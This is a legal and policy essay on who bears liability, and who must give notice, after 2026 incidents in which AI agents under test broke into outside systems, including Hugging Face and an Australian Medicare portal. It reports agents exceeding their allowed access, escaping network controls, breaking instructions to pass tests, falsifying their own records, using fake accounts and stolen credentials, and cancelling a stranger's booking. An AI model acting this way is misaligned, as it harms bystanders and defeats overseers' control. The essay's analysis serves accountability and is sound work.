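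Two American senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would create criminal and civil liability for both operators and developers of agents that hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Every leading developer measures its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny that knowledge, and its liability would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is a negligence test, and people may fairly hesitate to imprison anyone for negligence.

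### Negligence

A victim can seek compensation without proving a crime. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

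B < P × L

In the earlier containment example, the expected outside harm is $100 per run, or $1 million over 10,000 runs. A second, fully independent barrier cuts the expected harm to $5 per run, preventing $950,000 of harm in total. If that barrier would have cost $500,000, leaving it out is negligent. A second barrier that shares its software with the first prevents only about $200,000 of harm, so a careful developer could leave it out at the same price.

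Hugging Face could make a strong case that OpenAI failed to take care. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over the internal package service, and it restarted the tests two days later with its product safeguards still off. It would be harder to show that Hugging Face's loss qualifies for compensation, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income. Hugging Face could answer that agents had entered and altered its own machines, which is a more direct injury than losing customers because of a leak nearby. OpenAI could reply that the flaws in the pipeline were partly to blame. In California, that argument would reduce the award without defeating the claim. A company with a $1 million loss and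 10% of the fault would still recover $900,000.

When several companies share control, a victim can sue more than one. The owners of the machines that ran Mythos 5's malicious package could blame Irregular for the open connection and Anthropic for running the model without its usual filters. Anthropic might argue that a client is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but that defense wouldn't cover Anthropic's own choices, and courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work.

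The gym member would have trouble proving almost every element of a claim. The user probably had no reason to expect the removal, and few courts would compensate someone for losing a place on a waiting list. Complaining to the gym would be far more useful than suing, because the gym has a contract with the member and can restore the place.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that if "you owned a tiger and you didn't put a lock on the cage", you would be responsible for what the tiger did. His analogy describes negligence, since the owner failed to lock the cage. The traditional American rule is stricter and holds the keeper of a wild animal liable for the injuries it inflicts even if the cage was securely locked.

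Courts apply similar *strict liability* to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so the victim need not show that the defendant was careless. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, the victim must show that the activity caused the harm, that it is not in common use, and that it creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

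Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off is not in common use. It is less clear whether such testing stays dangerous when done carefully. The break-ins at Irregular suggest it doesn't, because one check of the network would have prevented them all. The escape at OpenAI in September, a month after the company had announced new controls, is better evidence that risk remains. Hugging Face would still have to show "physical harm", which means injury to people or tangible property, and stealing credentials causes no such injury. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would fit the rule much better.

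The gym claim fails at once. Booking software is in common use, and nobody would call it highly dangerous.

### Liability for agents and employees

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The victim must prove that the person who harmed them was an employee, that the act was a legal wrong, and that it fell within the scope of employment.

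An employee can go beyond an assigned task and still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (England, 1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. His employer had expressly forbidden this but still had to pay damages, because the driver was going about the company's business. The agents at Hugging Face were in much the same position, because they broke their instructions to pass the test that OpenAI had set them.

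An AI agent is not an employee, and existing law doesn't establish that it can commit a wrong of its own. This could make it harder to hold a company liable for what its agent does, but it could also leave the company with fewer defenses. The law firm DLA Piper, quoted by AI Standard of Care, warns that companies can defend themselves when a human agent exceeds their authority, but may be strictly liable for everything an AI agent does.

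In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by handing the work to a machine that has none. They say the law should therefore judge AI agents by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or treat them as intending the foreseeable results of what they do. The people and companies behind the agent would be responsible for meeting those standards.

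A considerable advantage of Ayres and Balkin's proposal is that a court judging the incidents of 2026 would not have to decide whether Mythos 5 really believed the internet was simulated. It could ask whether a careful operator would have let an agent publish that package. Some agents arguably do have intentions, at least by the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, but those intentions would be no easier to attribute to the developer, so the remedy doesn't depend on whether agents have them.

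This route suits the gym case best of the four. If a human assistant had cancelled a stranger's booking to get his employer a place, the employer could not simply deny responsibility for what he did. But the user was a private individual trying out some software, and the loss would still be tiny.

### Product liability and the new European rules

In a product-liability claim, the victim must generally prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, the defendant must also have sold or distributed the product. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so there was no sale on which to base a claim. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would resolve the disagreement by classifying AI systems as products,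 according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a manufacturer can be liable for harm that nobody intended. The directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. These powers would help a victim who has no access to an agent's transcripts.

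Only natural persons may claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

If an agent sold in 2027 had a defect and deleted a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim for the loss under the EU's product liability directive. The stranger could not claim under the directive if the agent only copied the photographs, because it does not treat a breach of privacy as damage by itself. Relative reachability, a measure of an agent's side effects, has much the same gap, since it counts deletion heavily and copying hardly at all.

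Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim under it. The gym member couldn't have claimed either, even if the gym had been in Europe, because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss. Both would have to rely on national law, and the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025.

### Lawsuits and investigations

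Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which prohibits knowingly causing somebody's computer to be accessed without permission. LASST is seeking a court order against further intrusions but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

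LASST relies on AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026. The statute bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still dispute causation or say that the harm was unforeseeable, and LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

The lawsuit alleges actual knowledge or "willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. In American law, willful blindness usually means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests in July helps LASST argue that OpenAI had such a belief. But missing an alarm does not amount to deliberate avoidance, and the public record contains little evidence that OpenAI deliberately avoided confirmation.

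LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. That argument has some legal support, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI has admitted to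 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as restitution and the surrender of any profits. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalty could reach $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions at Hugging Face as a violation, the total could reach $88 million. The court orders Bonta is seeking could matter more than the fines, since they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

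Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it had them under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a wider suit it brought in June.

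The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can show that a practice is unfair without proving intent, but it must show substantial injury to consumers, and most of the known victims are organisations.

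Criminal charges look less likely. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes, which would leave out every developer in these incidents. As of early December, no court had ruled on who was responsible for any of them.

### Who should bear the cost

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and hold developers strictly liable. Under negligence, a developer that installs the second barrier in the earlier example owes nothing for the $50,000 of expected harm that remains. Under strict liability it pays for that harm, so it has a reason to look for precautions no court has thought of, and to drop any run worth less to it than the $5 of harm the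 run is expected to cause.

Weil is mainly worried about disasters too large for any company to pay for. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same danger. Suppose a practice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 million. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a small accident that ends up in court. If the developer must pay an extra $1 billion for each small accident, its expected extra payment is $1 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million chance, and experts disagree about such numbers by several orders of magnitude.

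The best argument for requiring fault is that some risky activities also benefit outsiders. AISI tests models so that governments learn what they can do before criminals do. A strict liability rule would make it pay for the harm its tests cause without rewarding it for the harm they prevent, so it might run too few. A negligence trial also requires a judge to say what careful testing looks like, which other developers can then copy. The weakness of requiring fault is that victims may lack the evidence to prove it. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and couldn't read everything, and the owner of a hijacked account would see far less, at least before a court ordered disclosure.

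In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi suggested looking for the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. For the tests, that party is nearly always whoever controls the network. Suppose Irregular could have checked its connection for $10,000, while better screening of new software packages would have cost each machine owner $1,000. Screening would have cost the 15 owners whose machines ran the malicious package $15,000 in total, but thousands of owners would have had to pay for it because nobody knew in advance which 15 would be affected.

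In practice, the three positions give the same answer for most of the hacking tests, where the organisations running them were best placed to prevent the harm and arguably failed to take care. They give different answers for the gym. Under strict liability, the developer of the model is responsible. Under a fault rule, perhaps nobody is. Under Calabresi's test, whoever runs the booking system is responsible, because letting customers cancel only their own reservations is a cheap and obvious repair. Calabresi's answer seems right for preventing another removal, but it is less satisfying as a judgement on this one, because a flaw in the booking system doesn't excuse exploiting it.

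### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame for harm done by machines that learn. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The manufacturer can't predict what a machine will do after it has learned from new experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they do is nobody's fault.

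The gym case supports Matthias's argument. The user asked an ordinary question, Steinberger wrote software for many kinds of errands, and the developer trained the model for many tasks. Nobody chose the agent's method or knew of it in advance.

Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that we should see such machines as working with the people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or change them, and that those people are responsible. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), pointing out that holding people responsible includes asking them to explain themselves and put things right, which we can still do when nobody foresaw the particular harm.

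The critics have the stronger argument about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could not have predicted which company its agents would attack, but it didn't need to, because it knew that agents had already got out of bounds and it could have left the tests switched off. When many employees share a decision, it may be hard to blame any one of them, but that is an old problem with companies and has little to do with machine learning.

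Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish the gap in blame from other gaps, including one in public accountability, where citizens can't get an explanation from those in charge. California's complaint is partly about this accountability gap. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). If he is right, the accountability gap has little to do with how unpredictable the agents were, and OpenAI could close it by handing over its records.

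Nobody seems to be to blame for small, unforeseen harms like the gym removal. The people harmed can still be compensated without anyone being found at fault, just as strict liability has long made owners pay for injuries caused by their escaped tigers.

### What became foreseeable after July 2026

OpenAI described its models' behaviour as "unexpected" and "unprecedented". An unprecedented event can still be foreseeable, because foreseeability in negligence law generally depends on whether a careful person would have expected that kind of harm, even if they couldn't have predicted exactly how it would happen.

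In the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo sees a warning in the ExploitGym paper of May 2026, in which GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through flaws other than the assigned ones. This warning is fairly weak because those shortcuts all stayed inside the test. OpenAI's own records contain a much stronger one. By 7 July the company knew that its agents had seized control of an internet-connected service, and harm to somebody on the internet was the natural thing to fear.

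Other developers and testers had warning of the risk from 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged the attack. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, in a test that gave them open internet access and no rules for using it. AISI could have paused the test in those four days, though it did not have time to redesign it. A developer or tester that gave agents the same access without rules in December would have a much weaker excuse.

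Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the company behind the first such incident could claim not to have known what its agents might do. He thinks that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing". This probably goes too far for the criminal law. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but courts don't generally treat that statistical knowledge as an intention to kill. Publicity about earlier incidents makes *recklessness* easier to prove, because recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

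Publicity can also hurt the victims. If everybody knows that agents may break in, a defendant can argue that a careful company would have protected itself better. Bonta rejects this argument in his complaint, writing that the public should not have to bear the cost of defending itself against "unsafe experiments". He is right about strangers whose machines happened to be in the way. But a platform that hosts other people's data is in a somewhat different position, because it already owes its customers decent security against human hackers.

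The public record changes much less for ordinary users. Someone who gives an assistant access to a booking account next year could look up a report of the gym removal, but most people won't. The companies that supply models and assistant software have certainly seen such reports, so they are mainly responsible for foreseeing these shortcuts.

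## Detecting the harm, telling those affected and repairing it

People can't respond to an intrusion, whether by changing a password or suing, until they know it happened. When an agent harms an outsider, the developer usually has the fullest record, a transcript of the agent's actions and the reasoning behind them, while the outsider may have only a server log or no record.

Logs can also make the wrong people look responsible. OpenAI's agents worked through a Modal customer's application and signed in with strangers' credentials, so their activity seemed to come from bystanders. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. Most of the agents were running on a model that only a few OpenAI staff could use. The owners of the private datasets depended on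 Hugging Face for information about the intrusion, and Hugging Face depended on OpenAI.

### From the act to the notice

| Case (all 2026) | First known act | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Time from act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, but Anthropic could not reach one organisation | Three to four months, for the earliest |
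| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | By September | At least six months |
| AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub, before AISI's report of 4 August | Ten days at most |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Email on 10 September | 83 days |

Published accounts date the Medicare breach to either 18 or 19 June. Both dates are right, because it was still 18 June in California when the breach happened on 19 June in Australia. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, puts the breach at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June.

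Of the organisations whose systems agents entered, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion itself. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. An alert led AISI to end its runs within an hour, but its agents had already been acting against real people for up to three days before the alert.

Each delay has two parts. The first lasts until the developer finds the incident, which depends on whether the developer is looking. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack. The second lasts from then until the developer tells those affected, and its length is almost entirely the developer's choice. Anthropic took three days, while OpenAI took at least 29 to tell Services Australia. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so it may have had many episodes to sort through, but it didn't need to finish sorting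 them before sending a short warning about an open flaw in a government server.

Anyone else who found the flaw could still use it. If there were a 1% chance each day that a criminal would find it, the chance would be about 57% over the 83 days, and about 25% over the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and the agency did not.

OpenAI's email was a reasonable notice. It described what the agent had read, mentioned a test file it had created on the server, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email, and the government was responsible for that part of the delay.

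Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed.

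Warnings can also fail to reach the people at a developer who need to act on them. According to OpenAI, around 26 May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or what it meant. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

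Also on 26 May, other agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI disclosed this in August and has no evidence connecting it to the July attack. Its account doesn't mention contacting the tokens' owners, who may still not know that the agents acted under their names.

### What the victims received

The main remedy has been giving information to those affected. Hugging Face received it only after it had started its own repairs and apologised to its users for the disruption.

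OpenAI began removing the material that its agents had left publicly accessible in the stranger's account at Organization 1. It also reported the flaws in its package service to JFrog, the software's maker, and helped test the fixes. These fixes protect other companies that run the software.

Anthropic helped more directly, working with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage and giving the team behind PyPI the technical details of the malicious package. By September, Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties, but it did not list them. Its July count of three affected organisations left out the owners of 14 of the 15 machines that had run the package, so it is unclear whether anyone told those owners.

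AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had interacted with. Notification matters because a volunteer who has argued with several invented people deserves to know that they were invented and which of his other correspondents were real.

None of these accounts records compensation. Notifying victims and giving them technical help costs a developer little compared with a forensic investigation, and the victim still has to pay for the investigation, the rebuilding and the lost working time. Nor can notice and help undo the copying of files or restore deleted records that have no backup.

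### Whom the law requires a developer to tell

Data-breach law makes the organisation that held the data responsible for reporting a breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that organisation must normally tell a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data. If the breach puts people at high risk, the organisation must tell them too. American states have similar laws. After the July attack, such duties would have fallen on Hugging Face, the victim, while OpenAI was in the position of the intruder. Lawmakers did not expect intruders to notify anyone, but a developer can be identified and contacted, and it has a complete record of what it took.

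The 72 hours also start only when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, which gives little protection to people whose data is held by an organisation that has not noticed one. For the companies that learned of Claude's break-ins from Anthropic, the period could not have started before 27 July. These laws cover only personal data, so they usually do not apply to a stolen test dataset or a copy of private source code.

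California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As far as anyone has reported, Hugging Face's losses were far below those thresholds.

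SB 53 includes one category of incident that requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its network controls and experimented with falsifying their own records during a test designed to measure something else. This arguably qualifies, though small trials aimed at an automated scorer may not show the required increase in risk. Any report would go to the state and be exempt from public-records requests, and nothing in SB 53 requires a developer to tell the victim.

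The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act doesn't require providers to notify the victim. It also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion probably covers the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI would have a harder time applying it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

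US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). These powers would help only once somebody knew which system to stop, and on 13 July Hugging Face could not have told the government whose agents to shut down.

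Hugging Face's chief executive has called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, which is closer to what his company lacked. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* describes him as ambivalent about the kill-switch bill. Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is not yet settled whether the legislation will include notice to victims.

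A developer can have good reason to delay a public announcement, since publicity about an unrepaired flaw helps criminals. Australian officials had a different concern, that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Neither concern justifies failing to tell the system's owner. A law could require private notice within a few days of discovery, whatever the size of the loss, and leave the public account until later. Private notice is harder when the developer can't find the victim, as happened to Anthropic in July, or when there are thousands of victims. In those cases, a public notice may be the only kind that reaches anyone.

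### Outside investigators at OpenAI

A victim who receives a notice still has to trust the developer's account of what happened. Independent investigators can check that account, but so far they have done so by invitation.

METR's 29 July agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

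The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. A thorough investigation could take weeks or months, but METR had six days at OpenAI. It got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but could not run the main model or search the training data. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could no longer use that model either.

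The six days were split across three visits. For the first two, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back with 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The new material substantially changed METR's understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, but the change also shows how much an investigator's conclusions can depend on which files the company hands over. If OpenAI had stopped at the two days originally planned, METR would have published a thinner report and might not have known what it was missing.

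METR says it accepts such terms because its work depends on good relations with developers, and because it doesn't want to give them a reason to keep outsiders away after the next serious incident. It admits that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The report's tone therefore calls for some caution. Its substance is more reliable, since METR publicly contradicted OpenAI on the agents' main motive and wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

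### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms are broader. METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents was initially to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. Anthropic discovered the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, before the investigation had properly begun.

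In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

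That last right is valuable because readers will at least know when METR thinks a company is hiding something without good reason. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was written under those terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they did not independently check the incidents.

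In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared building that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

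Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the new terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the complaint, but the point about numbers still holds. If six researchers divided the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, each would have about 80 million to read, so they will have to rely on AI models for most of the reading, as METR did at OpenAI. The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR's only sanctions are to publish, or to leave and explain why.

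Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She thinks talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor could offer only an opinion. She would rather have companies publish the evidence so that many people can debate it. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 transcript, but OpenAI's limit on quoting the agents' reasoning leaves outsiders with much less evidence to examine.

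The AISI case shows why a second opinion is useful even without an agreed standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside a report from AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they could tell they were being tested. Someone who read only one of the reports might have taken its explanation as settled. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but the incident happened in AISI's own test. AISI says it intends to have METR review the case.

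These investigations focus mostly on why the agents acted as they did, which developers need to know to prevent the next attack. Victims first want to know what the agents took and where the copies went, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in. Hugging Face may get to ask such questions as an evaluator rather than a victim, since Anthropic is in early discussions with it about taking on that role.
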